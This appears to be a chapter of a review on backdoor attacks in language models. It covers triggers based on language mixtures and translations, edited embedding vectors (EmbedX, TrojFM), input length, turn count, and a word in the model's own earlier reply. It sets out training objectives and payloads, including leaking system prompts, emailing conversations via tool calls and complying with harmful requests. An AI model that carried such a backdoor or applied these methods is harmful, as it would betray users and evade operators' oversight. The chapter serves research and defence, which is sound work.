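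The experiments used Llama 3 8B and two Qwen2 models, with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The attack success rate was 100% for all three models on classifying film reviews and on predicting the star rating of product reviews. On question answering, it was 100% for Llama, 91% for the larger Qwen2 model and 92.5% for the smaller one. When the trigger was a rare word, "cf", the rate on question answering was much lower, at 67% for Llama and about 32% for the Qwen2 models.

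Zheng and colleagues then changed the triggered prompts to see what Llama 3 had learned. ASR stayed at 100% when a different system did the translating, so the model wasn't reacting to one translator's choice of words. ASR fell to 0% when they replaced one of the three languages with another, or broke the sequence by removing or swapping languages. Few backdoors in the literature match their intended trigger condition so closely.

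The precision is a little puzzling, because a model that reacted to any mixture of languages would fit the training data just as well as one that had learned the exact sequence. As Zheng and colleagues describe the data, each clean text is in a single language, and in the film-review dataset that language is always English. The test is worth repeating with several wrong orders, with results reported separately for each.

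Mixed-language prompts are common, which helps an attacker hide a mixed-language trigger but also means that users can activate it by accident. For example, someone who pastes a German letter under an English instruction would activate an English–German trigger. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend more complex patterns. With 20 languages, there are 6,840 ordered sequences of three different ones, and a tester who tries each language separately will not find the trigger.

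### From one language to the others

In *TuBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) ask whether poisoning fine-tuning data in one or two languages puts speakers of other languages at risk. The trigger is a short sentence at the end of the request, "I like this topic." The attacker might poison only Spanish examples, using the Spanish version of the sentence. At test time, a French request ends with the French version. The fine-tuning data never pairs the French sentence with the payload, so the backdoor works in French only if the model connects the two sentences by their meaning.

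This could happen because a multilingual model often produces similar activations in its middle layers for a Spanish sentence and its French translation, even though their tokens are mostly different. This lets the model use in French what it learned in Spanish. By the same reasoning as for realignment, a training step on a triggered Spanish prompt should also push its French translation towards the payload, and more strongly the more the activations overlap.

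The language of the payload also matters. If the payload is a refusal in Spanish, training makes Spanish words more likely, and the model must still generalise to refusing in French. A payload that uses the same words in every language should therefore transfer more easily.

He and colleagues mostly tested the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples in each of 12 languages. In the runs below, they poisoned 20% of the Spanish and 20% of the Indonesian examples, about 3.3% of the whole dataset. The table shows their average ASR for three groups of languages. BLOOM was not pretrained on the languages in the last column.

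| Payload | Spanish, Indonesian (poisoned) | English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese, Chinese | German, Russian, Japanese, Korean, Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed hateful sentence in English | 100% | 96.4% | 11.5% |
| A refusal in English | 99.9% | 99.6% | 39.8% |
| A refusal in the user's language | 99.6% | 85.3% | 12.7% |
| Mention of a defunct airline | 100% | 99.1% | 1.2% |

Transfer is nearly complete for languages that BLOOM learned in pretraining and weak for most of the others, with exceptions such as Russian, where the English refusal had an ASR of 82.3%. This is good evidence that shared representations explain the transfer, because the model and the poisoned data are the same in both columns. As expected, the refusals transfer less well when the model has to write them in the user's language.

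Poisoning a single language gave patchier results on BLOOM. For the airline's name, it transferred poorly to most languages other than English and Spanish.

He and colleagues also looked at the model's activations at the last token of each request. Among requests in other languages, those that produced the payload had activations closer to those of the poisoned requests than those that didn't. This also fits the explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the table because the model is about to start its reply at the last token. Two requests may have similar activations there only because they lead to the same reply.

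A trigger works better across languages in its original wording than in translation. When He et al. put the English trigger sentence at the end of every request, regardless of the request's language, the average attack success rate exceeded 95% for three of the payloads, about 35 percentage points higher than with translated triggers. Recognising the same string in a new setting is easier than recognising its meaning in another language.

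### Larger models and stronger models

When He and colleagues compared versions of BLOOM from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, the backdoor transferred better in larger models, with average ASR over the 12 languages rising with size. For refusals in the user's language, the largest model's average was almost twice the smallest one's.

Those averages include the two poisoned languages, Spanish and Indonesian, so they understate how much the transfer grew. The largest model averaged about 57% in this setting, which puts the smallest near 29%. The poisoned languages can account for at most 17 points of that 29%. The other ten must then have averaged roughly 15% on the smallest model, compared with 49% on the largest, so even a model with 560 million parameters showed some transfer.

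Backdoors spread between languages much more in commercial models. When He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on French data with 20% of the examples poisoned, it refused triggered requests in the user's own language 99.5% of the time on average over the 12 languages. The difference between commercial models was clearest when Thai was the poisoned language, with the backdoor reaching the other languages 3.7% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 95.0% of the time on GPT-4o. He and colleagues conclude that models become more vulnerable as they get better at connecting languages.

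Their most striking claim, an average success rate of 99% across 26 languages, comes from a test that changed only the language of the requested reply. The request and the trigger stayed in the poisoned language, French or Chinese. The test shows that the payload can carry over into other languages, which is less surprising than a trigger doing so.

General ability doesn't reliably predict the attack's success either. Gemma 7B had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 95% across three payloads. Llama 3 8B, which beats Gemma on several standard benchmarks, averaged under 12% for the hateful sentence and for refusals in English. The attack had little effect on it even in the poisoned languages. Llama 3 often produced the payload in the user's language when the attack called for English. Counting those replies raised its ASR, but it was still lower than the other models'.

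He and colleagues judge normal behaviour mainly by accuracy on four multilingual benchmarks, but that accuracy does not measure the false activation rate in each language.

### The same trigger on other models

*Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* (Beniwal, Panda and Singh, 2025) found that a backdoor transferred strongly between languages in one model and hardly at all in another. They fine-tuned three multilingual models with LoRA to rate how toxic a sentence is, using data in English, Spanish, German, Italian, Hindi and Portuguese. They added "cf" to neutral sentences in one language at a time and labelled those sentences toxic. The trigger was the same string in every language, so the models did not need to recognise a translated version of it.

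Beniwal and colleagues report average success rates of 71.6% for Gemma, 18.4% for Llama and 13.5% for Aya at a poisoning rate of 3.3%. These averages include the poisoned language itself, although they present them as rates of cross-lingual transfer. The table uses their results for each pair of languages to separate success in the poisoned language from transfer to other languages.

| Model | Poisoning rate | Average ASR in the poisoned language | Average ASR in the other five |
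|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 2.5% | 96.0% | 57.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.3% | 97.5% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2% | 89.2% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 55.6% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.2% | 88.0% | 8.6% |
| Aya 8B | 2.5% | 73.4% | 2.3% |
| Aya 8B | 3.3% | 74.8% | 1.2% |
| Aya 8B | 4.2% | 74.6% | 0.9% |

The Aya result is the most informative because the backdoor worked in the poisoned language but hardly ever in others, even though Aya was designed to be multilingual. Shared representations may make transfer between languages possible, but they don't guarantee it.

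When Gemma was poisoned in English, ASR in the other languages was between 83% and 100% at the middle poisoning rate but at most 2.4% at the highest, which is odd because the model had more poisoned examples to learn from. Aya's results suggest a possible reason. The highest rate cut its clean accuracy in the poisoned language by 14 to 23 percentage points but barely changed it in the others. With so many neutral sentences labelled toxic in one language, a model may start to treat the language itself as part of the trigger. Beniwal and colleagues don't report false activations, so this remains a guess.

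They also tried the word "Google", with broadly similar results, and a spelling of "cf" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. They say results for the two spellings differ by less than one percentage point, but their results for Gemma contradict this. At the middle poisoning rate, ASR on Hindi text after poisoning in the other languages was between 53% and 93% with "cf", and below 1% with the Devanagari spelling. The other figures are identical for both spellings, which suggests that they changed the spelling only in Hindi text. The backdoor in Gemma apparently carried across languages only when the trigger was exactly the same string.

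### How much the zero result shows

Li and colleagues tried to reproduce TuBA on smaller models and found no transfer between languages. They fine-tuned Llama 1B, Llama 3B and Qwen 4B on 2,000 examples each in English, Chinese and French. They poisoned either English or Chinese by replacing 200 of its examples with versions whose responses mentioned McDonald's. They either inserted the mention at a random point or had GPT-5.1 rewrite the examples to read naturally. They tested every combination of model, poisoned language and insertion method in the two unpoisoned languages, and the attack success rate was 0% in all 24 cases.

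A backdoor has to work in one language before it can transfer to another. On Llama 3B, English poisoning gave an English ASR of 0.7% (two of 300 replies) with inserted phrases and 1.0% (three of 300) with rewritten ones. Even with perfect transfer, 300 French prompts would produce no successes about one time in seven at the lower rate and one time in 20 at the higher rate, so these results are not enough to distinguish perfect transfer from no transfer.

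Chinese poisoning is a better test of transfer than English poisoning, because Li and colleagues found a far higher attack success rate (ASR) in the poisoned language when that language was Chinese. Zero successes in 300 prompts means that the true rate in another language was probably no more than about 1%. Where the backdoor worked well in Chinese, a rate that low means it failed to transfer.

Several things other than size could explain the failure. He and colleagues got their high BLOOM figures by poisoning 1,000 examples in each of two languages, while Li and colleagues poisoned 200 in one. The payload could also be a cause, because Li and colleagues used the restaurant's Chinese name in the Chinese examples, so a model would have to translate the name before an English test could detect it. It is unclear from their description which version of the name counted as a success in French.

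Their description also mentions the phrase in the responses but no trigger in the requests. If there was no trigger, only the language could signal when to produce the phrase, and nine tenths of the examples in that language had normal answers. A model that fitted such data would give the payload a probability of about 10%, and would almost never write it if it always chose the most likely next word. That could explain the 1% in English, but not the much higher rate in Chinese.

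Li and colleagues suggest that models of this size don't connect languages well enough for a backdoor to spread. The rise with model size on BLOOM partly supports this, but the smallest BLOOM model apparently still showed some transfer, even though it was about half the size of the smallest model Li and colleagues used. Llama 3 8B had also resisted TuBA in the poisoned languages, so model family may matter as much as the number of parameters.

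A fair test would start with a backdoor that works on nearly every triggered prompt in the poisoned language, and report the attack success rate in other languages as a share of the rate in that language. It should include BLOOM 7.1B, to check that the code can reproduce a known success, and several sizes of one model family trained on the same data. The payload should be recognisable in any language, as a refusal is. Testing each model with both the original trigger and its translation would show whether the backdoor responds to the trigger's exact wording or its meaning. Untriggered prompts in every language would reveal false activations.

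### Translating the input

Filters that look for out-of-place words do little when the trigger is the language of the whole prompt, such as German. On mBERT, such a filter lowered the ASR of Wang and colleagues' language triggers by 1 to 12 percentage points, compared with 23 and 36 points for a fixed sentence. Translation is a more direct defence because it removes the trigger language. Wang and colleagues suggest translating every prompt into English before it reaches the model. They infer that this would work from the models' normal behaviour on English prompts and do not report a test of it.

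Zheng and colleagues tested a version of the idea on Llama 3. They translated each mixed-language text into one of the languages it contained, chosen at random, both before fine-tuning and when the model was in use. ASR fell from 100% to between 33% and 36%, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

The remaining third probably comes from the training data. Translation changes a poisoned prompt but leaves the payload in its answer, and it doesn't change the clean texts, which are already in one language. The model can then learn to associate the payload with wording typical of machine translation. Zheng and colleagues similarly warn that an attacker could use such differences in wording as a trigger. Removing mixed-language examples from the training data might work better, but it would also remove many legitimate ones.

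Translation offers no such protection against a backdoor like TuBA, because it translates the trigger too. When BLOOM was poisoned in Spanish and Indonesian, the trigger produced the hateful sentence for 0% of German prompts and 95% of English ones. If the company translated every prompt into English, a previously harmless German prompt containing the trigger would probably produce the payload. This assumes the trigger still works after translation, and nobody seems to have tested it. Topic triggers would also survive translation, since a question about sport is still about sport in English.

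Translating every prompt into English would make a model considerably less useful to ordinary users. Wang and colleagues themselves advise against it, because it wastes what a model knows about each language and can distort what the user meant. If a French speaker asked whether a letter should use "tu" or "vous", the distinction would be lost, because both words translate as "you". Translation would also remove the original wording that a model needs to correct someone's grammar, explain a pun or check a translation. People who don't write in English would be harmed most, and they are also the group that a language trigger is likely to target.

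A developer can get some of the benefit without this drawback by using translation in testing instead. Asking a model the same few hundred questions in each language it supports and comparing the answers should expose a backdoor that a single language activates. The testers would need to read those languages or rely on a translator, and to allow for ordinary differences in answer quality between languages.

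## Triggers in the embedding space

In the cross-language attacks above, a translated trigger worked only if the model already connected it with the original. An attacker who can change the weights can create this connection directly by editing the embedding table, where each row is one token's embedding. Later layers work with these rows instead of the text, so they couldn't tell "truck", "lorry" and the French "camion" apart if the three had identical rows.

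The attacker can then use a trigger vector that doesn't correspond to any word. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts numbers in whatever direction lowers a loss, can find an effective one. It can't search through words in the same way, because a word like "truck" can't be adjusted slightly. But users can't type such a trigger, since text can only produce the vectors in the embedding table.

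### Why the nearest word isn't close enough

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* that replacing a trained vector with the token whose embedding is nearest does not work. They trained a vector that makes a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, add words such as "Wait" and "But" after each step. With the vector in front of 50 maths problems, a Llama-based model reached the limit of 4,000 tokens every time, compared with 2% of the time without it. When they replaced the vector with the nearest token, the loss usually returned to its level before training.

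Zhang and colleagues explain that replacing the vector with the nearest token's embedding usually moves it too far to keep its effect. Adding noise during training, which should make the vector less sensitive to such moves, didn't fully solve the problem. They therefore wrote the vector into the embedding table as the entry for a chosen trigger. The attack then succeeded 100% of the time on four reasoning models.

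Changing the embedding table is an older idea. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) did this to BERT, an earlier model, after fine-tuning it to classify text. They chose a rare word such as "cf" and trained only that word's embedding until sentences containing the word received the target label. They didn't need data from the task, since general text with the word inserted was enough.

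The altered classifier does exactly the same calculation as before on any text without "cf", so its accuracy on that text cannot change. Few backdoors have this guarantee. It is weaker for some models that generate text, because they also use the embedding table to score possible next tokens, so changing a token's row affects how often the model writes that token.

### How EmbedX ties many words to one vector

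*EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that people use different words for the same thing. (This Yan is not the lead author of the Virtual Prompt Injection paper.) If the trigger is "truck", American users will activate the payload by accident, while British users who write "lorry" never will. An attacker could train the model on each new word, but every round takes time and may weaken the earlier triggers. EmbedX instead trains the model on one vector and attaches words to it afterwards.

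In the first stage, the attacker freezes the model's weights θ and looks for a vector φ that already pushes the model towards the payload *y*\*. If *p*(*y*\* | *x*, φ) is the probability of the payload when φ is inserted among the embeddings of prompt *x*, the main part of the loss is

L₁(φ) = −Σ log *p*(*y*\* | *x*, φ) + *R*(φ),

where *R*(φ) measures how much the output changes when φ is slightly disturbed. A low *R* means that vectors close to φ have the same effect, which matters later because the words will only come close to it.

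In the second stage, the attacker keeps φ fixed and fine-tunes the model on clean and poisoned examples together:

L₂(θ) = −β₁ Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*) − β₂ Σ log *p*(*y*\* | *x*, φ).

β₁ and β₂ set the balance between normal behaviour and the backdoor. The objective is otherwise the ordinary backdoor objective given earlier, with the vector in place of a trigger phrase. EmbedX also adds training terms that make the model's internal representations of triggered inputs more like those of clean ones, so that the backdoor is harder to detect.

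The third stage connects the vector to text. For each chosen word *t*, the attacker changes only that word's embedding *e*, to reduce

L₃(*e*) = (distance from *e* to φ) + (penalty for moving *e* away from its original value).

The penalty helps the word keep some of its meaning. To add another word, the attacker repeats only this last stage, without poisoned examples or further training of the other weights.

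### A small example in two dimensions

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and the trained vector is φ = (4, 3). One neuron in the model computes the score 0.8*a* + 0.6*b* for a word with embedding (*a*, *b*), and the payload appears if any word in the prompt scores above 4. The vector φ scores 5. The attacker moves the embeddings of three words nine tenths of the way towards φ and leaves the embedding of "van" unchanged.

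| Word | Original embedding | Score | New embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truck | (1, −1) | 0.2 | (3.7, 2.6) | 4.52 |
| lorry | (0, 0) | 0 | (3.6, 2.7) | 4.50 |
| camion | (−1, 3) | 1.0 | (3.5, 3.0) | 4.60 |
| van | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 | unchanged | 0.1 |

All three moved words now activate the payload, even though none of them reaches φ exactly. The same neuron responds to each word, so adding a fourth would only require moving one more point. "Van" originally lay halfway between "truck" and "lorry", but it doesn't activate the payload because activation depends on a word's current position, not its meaning.

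The example also shows why the nearest word to φ is a poor substitute for it. Before the attacker moved anything, the nearest word was "van", at a distance of about 4.9, and its score was far below the threshold. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and a real model has no single neuron with a clear threshold, but the same reasoning applies.

### What EmbedX achieved

Yan and colleagues tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters, from the BLOOM, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. On four text-classification tasks, where the payload was a fixed label, ASR was 100% for every model and trigger word. A composite trigger did equally well, so the difference is mainly in the time installation takes. The table shows the time in seconds to install one word in BLOOM and then add two more, for a model that classifies film reviews.

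| Attack | First word | Second word | Third word | Total | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard word trigger | 4,102 | 428 | 474 | 5,004 | 90.0% |
| Composite trigger | 4,974 | 1,360 | 1,283 | 7,617 | 96.2% |
| EmbedX | 4,287 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 4,288 | 96.0% |

Yan and colleagues describe EmbedX as thousands of times faster than traditional methods. For the second trigger word, it was about 2,500 times faster than the composite attack but only about 780 times faster than the standard one. Over the whole job, it took 14% less time than the standard attack, because nearly all the time goes into the first word. Yan and colleagues compared it only with attacks in which the model learns the trigger words one after another. An attacker who knew all the words in advance could put them into a single training run, which would avoid the repeated training and the forgetting. The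 main advantage of EmbedX is that an attacker can add words later.

Clean accuracy was between 89% and 98% across the four tasks. The claim that EmbedX improves accuracy is based on a comparison with other attacks, which it often outperformed, and not with an unpoisoned model. Yan and colleagues did include an unpoisoned model when they tested general knowledge with an exam, on which they report comparable accuracy for EmbedX and the other attacks.

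In another test, they attached ten common words, including "truck", "report" and "balance", to one vector in Llama 3 8B. The payload was a fixed sentence inviting the user to click a link. ASR was 98% or 99% for every word, and the false activation rate was 1%. But users often write words like "report" in ordinary prompts. If each of the ten words appeared in 1% of prompts, the payload could appear in up to 10% of replies, and the model's owner would soon notice.

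EmbedX also worked in six languages, with an ASR of at least 96.4%. The attacker had moved a word in each language towards the vector, so this result doesn't show the kind of transfer that He and colleagues studied.

The tests of individual parts are less clear. When Yan and colleagues left out the term *R*, ASR fell only from 100% to about 96%, so moving the words seems to close most of the gap between vector and text. When they replaced the trained vector with a random one, BLOOM still had an ASR of 100% on film reviews, but its clean accuracy fell to 11.5%. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so the model may no longer have been writing proper labels. This suggests that the choice of vector matters, but the failed training run makes it hard to say how much.

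The test of later fine-tuning has a similar weakness. After fine-tuning on 3,000 additional examples, EmbedX's ASR was 87%, compared with 64% for the standard attack and 76% for the composite one. But clean accuracy had fallen to 48% for EmbedX and even lower for the others. Nobody would want to use these models, so the test provides little evidence about whether a backdoor would survive successful fine-tuning.

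### TrojFM: training only the trigger's embedding

In *TrojFM*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out to attack very large models with a single graphics processor, without knowing what tasks people would later use the models for. They chose adverbs such as "literally" as triggers and trained only the embeddings of the trigger's tokens, keeping the rest of the model frozen, as in the earlier work on BERT.

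Since they didn't know the task, they couldn't specify a payload. They instead trained the trigger to make different prompts look alike to the model. Let *h*(*x*) be the model's internal vector at the last token of prompt *x*, from which it predicts the first token of its reply. If *x* + *t* is the prompt with the trigger and *D* measures the difference in direction between two vectors, the loss is

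L = Σ *D*(*h*(*xᵢ* + *t*), *h*(*xⱼ* + *t*)) − λ Σ *D*(*h*(*xᵢ*), *h*(*xᵢ* + *t*)).

The first sum pulls the vectors of triggered prompts together, whatever the prompts are about. The second, weighted by λ, pushes each vector away from that of the prompt's clean version. If two prompts have nearly the same vector at the last token, their replies should also start in nearly the same way.

Khilar reports that TrojFM changes 1.96 × 10⁻⁵% (about 0.00002%) of the parameters of Llama 3 8B, with an attack success rate between 0.935 and 0.983. Both figures match the original paper, but each needs a qualification. The percentage would amount to about 1,600 parameters, but a single embedding in this model has 4,096, or about 0.00005% of the total. The published share therefore appears too low, though the true share is still tiny.

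Nie and colleagues define the success rate as the share of triggered inputs that the model puts into one majority class, not as how often a chosen payload appears. The lower rate comes from film reviews with two labels, where at least half of the inputs must fall into the larger class even if the trigger does nothing. The higher rate comes from news articles with four labels, where the minimum is a quarter. Both rates are well above these minimums, which shows that the trigger makes answers uniform but not that the attacker can choose them.

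On three larger models, the rate was between 0.80 and 0.92. For open questions, Nie and colleagues measured the similarity between answers to different triggered prompts, and the average ranged from 0.58 to 0.83. They don't report this similarity without the trigger, so it's hard to tell how much the attack added.

Clean accuracy on Llama 3 8B fell by less than one percentage point in both classification tasks. In principle, it shouldn't change on text without the trigger's tokens, but those tokens are ordinary adverbs or parts of them, which also occur in clean text. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this can slightly harm normal performance.

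EmbedX gives the attacker more control than TrojFM, but it requires fine-tuning the rest of the model. In the EmbedX paper's comparison, the older method of changing one word's embedding had an ASR of 72.5%, compared with 99% for EmbedX. This suggests that training the other weights makes a chosen payload more reliable. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) describes another attack, which trains a trigger word's vector and all the model's weights at the same time, with a penalty that keeps the vector near the word's original embedding.

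### Who is exposed

An attacker who can only contribute training data can't carry out these attacks. Poisoned data may cause the victim's training to change some embeddings, but the attacker can't choose the resulting vectors, and many fine-tuning runs freeze the embedding table. An ordinary LoRA adapter that contains no changes to the table can't deliver the altered embeddings either. The attacks therefore mainly threaten people who download complete models and people who use services built on those models. Someone who fine-tunes a trusted model on data from strangers is still exposed to other backdoors.

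A victim's later fine-tuning may also leave the altered embeddings unchanged, because the loss normally produces no gradient for the input embedding of a token that never appears in the new data. This may be part of the reason clean fine-tuning lowered TrojFM's success rate by at most about five percentage points on three large models. It can't be the full explanation, because fine-tuning also changes the layers that process the embedding.

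A defender who has the original model can compare its embedding table with the fine-tuned model's and look for rows that have moved unusually far, although the attacker can limit how far they move.

### Is the trigger the vector or the words?

Yan and colleagues say that the vector is the real trigger and that the words are only "fuses" that activate it. There is a good case for this, because during the second stage the model learns to connect the payload with φ and never trains on the words that the attacker will attach later. The same words also do nothing in an unaltered copy of the model.

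*Under the Skin* (2026) proposes that models which handle both images and text process embeddings the same way regardless of source, so the trigger vector could also come from an image. Words whose embeddings nobody deliberately changed may also act as triggers, as *TokenScanner* (2026) found with neighbouring tokens in image generators.

On the other hand, a trigger is part of the input, while the embedding table is part of the model. On this view, the words are the trigger, and the vector is part of the mechanism that responds to them. Users type the words, and a text filter can remove them. When Nie and colleagues had models rephrase each prompt before answering, TrojFM's success rate on the larger models fell to between 0.70 and 0.80, possibly because rephrasing sometimes removed the trigger.

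The EmbedX backdoor activates when the prompt contains one of the chosen words or, described inside the model, when one of the embeddings lies close enough to φ. The difference matters when someone tries to remove the backdoor. Restoring the original embedding of one chosen word disables that word, but the other weights still link φ to the payload, so the remaining words keep working. With TrojFM, restoring the trigger's embeddings recovers the original model, because the attacker changed nothing else.

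EmbedX therefore supports the idea that a trigger can be a class of inputs, but unlike inputs that share a topic or a language, "truck", "secret" and "debug" belong together only because an attacker moved them towards the same vector. A defender who found that a model reacted to questions about bread would have reason to try questions about cake, but finding "truck" and "secret" would give no reason to try "debug".

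## Triggers in the length, order and settings of a conversation

The trigger can also be a property of the conversation, such as its length, the number of user messages, or what the model said earlier. Inputs that meet such a condition need not share a word, a topic or a language, and ordinary users can meet some of these conditions just by continuing the conversation.

### How a model can tell how long its input is

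Attention, the part of each layer that combines information from different positions, can't by itself tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Developers therefore have to supply position information separately, and many open models do this with rotary position embeddings (RoPE). Attention compares a vector *q* from one position with a vector *k* from another, and RoPE first rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its position. For two-dimensional vectors at positions *m* and *n*, the comparison gives

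|*q*| |*k*| cos(φ + (*m* − *n*)θ),

where φ is the angle between the vectors before rotation and θ is a fixed step. The result depends on the distance *m* − *n* and not on either position alone. In a 100-token input, the model compares the last token with tokens up to 99 places back. In a 50-token input, no distance is greater than 49. Length therefore affects the activations whatever the words are.

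Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, used length as a trigger. If *L*(*x*) is the number of tokens in the input, including the chat format, their three kinds of condition are:

- a threshold, *L*(*x*) ≥ τ
- a band, τ₁ ≤ *L*(*x*) ≤ τ₂
- an exact length, *L*(*x*) = τ

To find out what the model was reacting to, they used a Gemma model with four billion parameters and a threshold of 90 tokens. The model sorted news articles into four topics, and the payload was the label "World". It gave that label to 24.2% of articles of 30 to 60 tokens, which matches the share of such articles that are world news. They then changed only the position numbers. Adding 40 or 80 to every position made no difference, but doubling the gaps between positions raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%.

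The formula predicts this, because a uniform shift leaves every distance unchanged, while tripling the gaps makes even a 30-token article span 87 positions. Running the stretched articles through a clean model would be a useful further check, because unnatural gaps might push any classifier towards a single answer.

### Learning a threshold from examples

The attacker in this study only contributes training data. The loss is the one given earlier, with *L*(*x*) ≥ τ as the condition *c*(*x*), so short examples have normal answers and long ones have the payload. Wen and colleagues used naturally long texts because a model trained on texts padded with filler might have learned to react to the filler instead of the length.

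Four models with about four to seven billion parameters learned all three kinds of condition, with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 96%. Gemma models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters did about equally well. The usual training set had 3,000 clean and 300 poisoned examples, but 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average ASR of 91.4%. A clean model has an ASR of about 25%, because the payload was one of four labels.

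The figure of 90 probably depends on how few of the victim's own examples are long. Souly and colleagues found that harmless data barely weakens a backdoor, but their harmless examples didn't contain the trigger. When the trigger is length, any long example with a normal answer trains the model not to produce the payload. Wen and colleagues tested this by adding 100 such examples. ASR fell to 78.1% for the exact length and 86.7% for the band, but only to 94.9% for the threshold.

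They take the last result as a sign that threshold triggers are robust. But if they used their usual 300 poisoned examples, three quarters of the long training examples still had the payload, and a model that always picks the most likely answer would produce the payload every time. A harder test would use a dataset in which normal long examples outnumber the poisoned ones. With 90 poisoned examples in a set of 52,000 instructions, 91 normal long ones would be enough.

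The learned length boundary is also imprecise, because nearby positions have similar rotations. The model can barely distinguish an input one token short of the threshold from one that reaches it. Adding more normal examples just below the threshold made the boundary more precise but slightly lowered the peak ASR.

Input length is also a weaker signal than an unusual word. When Wen and colleagues trained a model with a trigger that required both a long input and the token "cf" at the start, the model began to react to "cf" in short inputs, even though the training data included short "cf" examples with normal answers. It learned the combination only when they increased the share of contrast examples near the length threshold.

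### Backdoors that wait for a conversation to grow

A length trigger can also switch on more complicated behaviour than a wrong label. Wen and colleagues used one to make a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives it. They trained the model with ten system prompts, and it then revealed others it had never seen, so it had learned to copy whatever prompt was present. The threshold was 64 tokens, but the model leaked the prompt 15% of the time at 60 tokens and 55% at 63, and reached 100% only at 67. After they fine-tuned the model again on an unrelated task, classifying news, the success rate fell to about 40%.

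In another experiment, the payload was a tool call (a structured output that other software can carry out) that would email the conversation to an outside address. The simulated user held a normal conversation, and the only trigger was its growing length.

| Length of conversation | Trials | Tool call with the right content |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
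| 700 tokens or more | 32 | 75% |

The 75% figure represents 24 successes in 32 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 87%. A call counted as correct if its first 30 tokens matched the conversation, so the result doesn't show that the model could accurately copy a whole conversation. A real leak would also need software that sends emails without asking anyone. Wen and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that its reliability depends on the model, the tool-call format and the decoding settings, which control how a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Decoding matters most near the soft edge. If the payload has a probability of 40%, random sampling will often produce it, but a program that always picks the most likely option won't.

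An attacker who contributes data also can't control how a company sets up the model. The token count includes the chat format, so a system prompt of several hundred tokens would probably put every conversation past a threshold of 90 from the first message. The payload would then appear in every response, and the company would notice it before release. A much higher threshold avoids this but requires long training examples.

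### Counting turns

Conversations with more turns are usually longer, but a model can learn to react to the number of turns alone. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce the payload from its ninth reply onwards. Their loss is again based on the usual one, applied to every reply in a conversation, but it weights normal replies and payloads differently. It also includes one term that lowers the payload's probability on early turns and another meant to help the backdoor survive later changes to the model. The model isn't given the turn number but can infer it from the chat template, the fixed markers that software puts around each message to show who wrote it.

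The attacker here tampers with the code that computes the loss, perhaps through a training library that the victim downloads. This kind of access is not among the four described at the start. The altered code swaps in the payload during training, so someone who inspects the dataset on disk finds only ordinary conversations.

On four models with four to eight billion parameters, ASR averaged 98.1%, and only 0.04% of earlier turns contained the payload. On two other collections of conversations, ASR was 91.7% and the false activation rate was about 1% per turn. Even at that rate, about 8% of conversations would show the payload at least once in the first eight turns if errors were independent.

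Lu and colleagues also tested the effect of turn count separately from that of conversation length, using a DeepSeek model with eight billion parameters. At the ninth turn, the attack success rate was between 96.9% and 98.6%, whether the conversation had about 1,800 tokens or 3,900. At the eighth turn, with about 3,800 tokens, the payload appeared only 0.16% of the time. This is convincing evidence that the number of turns triggered the payload, at least within the range tested.

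The count depends on the template, however. Replacing the speakers' names with generic ones had little effect on most models, but rewriting the whole format cut ASR to below 5%. It also cut scores on a general knowledge exam by almost half, for both the clean and the backdoored model, so it is hardly a practical fix. The training conversations were also artificial, because Lu and colleagues made them by joining shorter ones after finding few long conversations in their source.

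A turn trigger could be very hard to investigate, because none of the messages need contain anything suspicious. Suppose a user reports a bad answer from the ninth turn. A support engineer who pastes the same question into a new conversation will get a good answer, because the question wasn't the trigger. The engineer would have to replay the whole conversation to reproduce the bad answer, and even then might blame the model's ordinary difficulty with long conversations.

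However, every user who reaches the ninth turn triggers the backdoor. The payload in the main experiment was a fixed sentence announcing that the model was backdoored, which users would quickly report. Lu and colleagues also tried a subtler payload, in which the model answered in a single sentence from the ninth turn onward. These answers were still relevant, but GPT-4 rated them 1.9 to 3.3 points lower than the clean model's on a ten-point scale. A company might tolerate this drop in quality for months without suspecting an attack.

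### A trigger in the model's own answer

A conversation also contains the model's earlier replies, and filters that check only what the user writes will miss a trigger there. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, used the word "dormant". (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who trained a vector to prolong a model's reasoning.) The model was to comply with a harmful request in the second turn if its own first answer, *a*₁, contained the word. The condition is therefore

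"dormant" appears in *a*₁, and the next request is harmful.

The attacker first asks an innocent question, perhaps about volcanoes, whose answer is likely to include the word "dormant", and then makes the harmful request. Each poisoned example had a matching contrast example with the same question and harmful request, in which the first answer said much the same thing without "dormant" and the second was a refusal.

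The table shows results when 5% of 1,000 training examples were poisoned. The last two columns give compliance when the first question was meant to produce the word but didn't, and when the first turn was an unrelated conversation.

| Model | Word appears in first answer | Complies if it appears | Complies if it doesn't | Complies after unrelated first turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 93.8% | 11.1% | 2% |
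| Mistral 7B | 50.5% | 100% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 22% | 100% | 17.3% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.5% | 83.8% | 0% | 0% |

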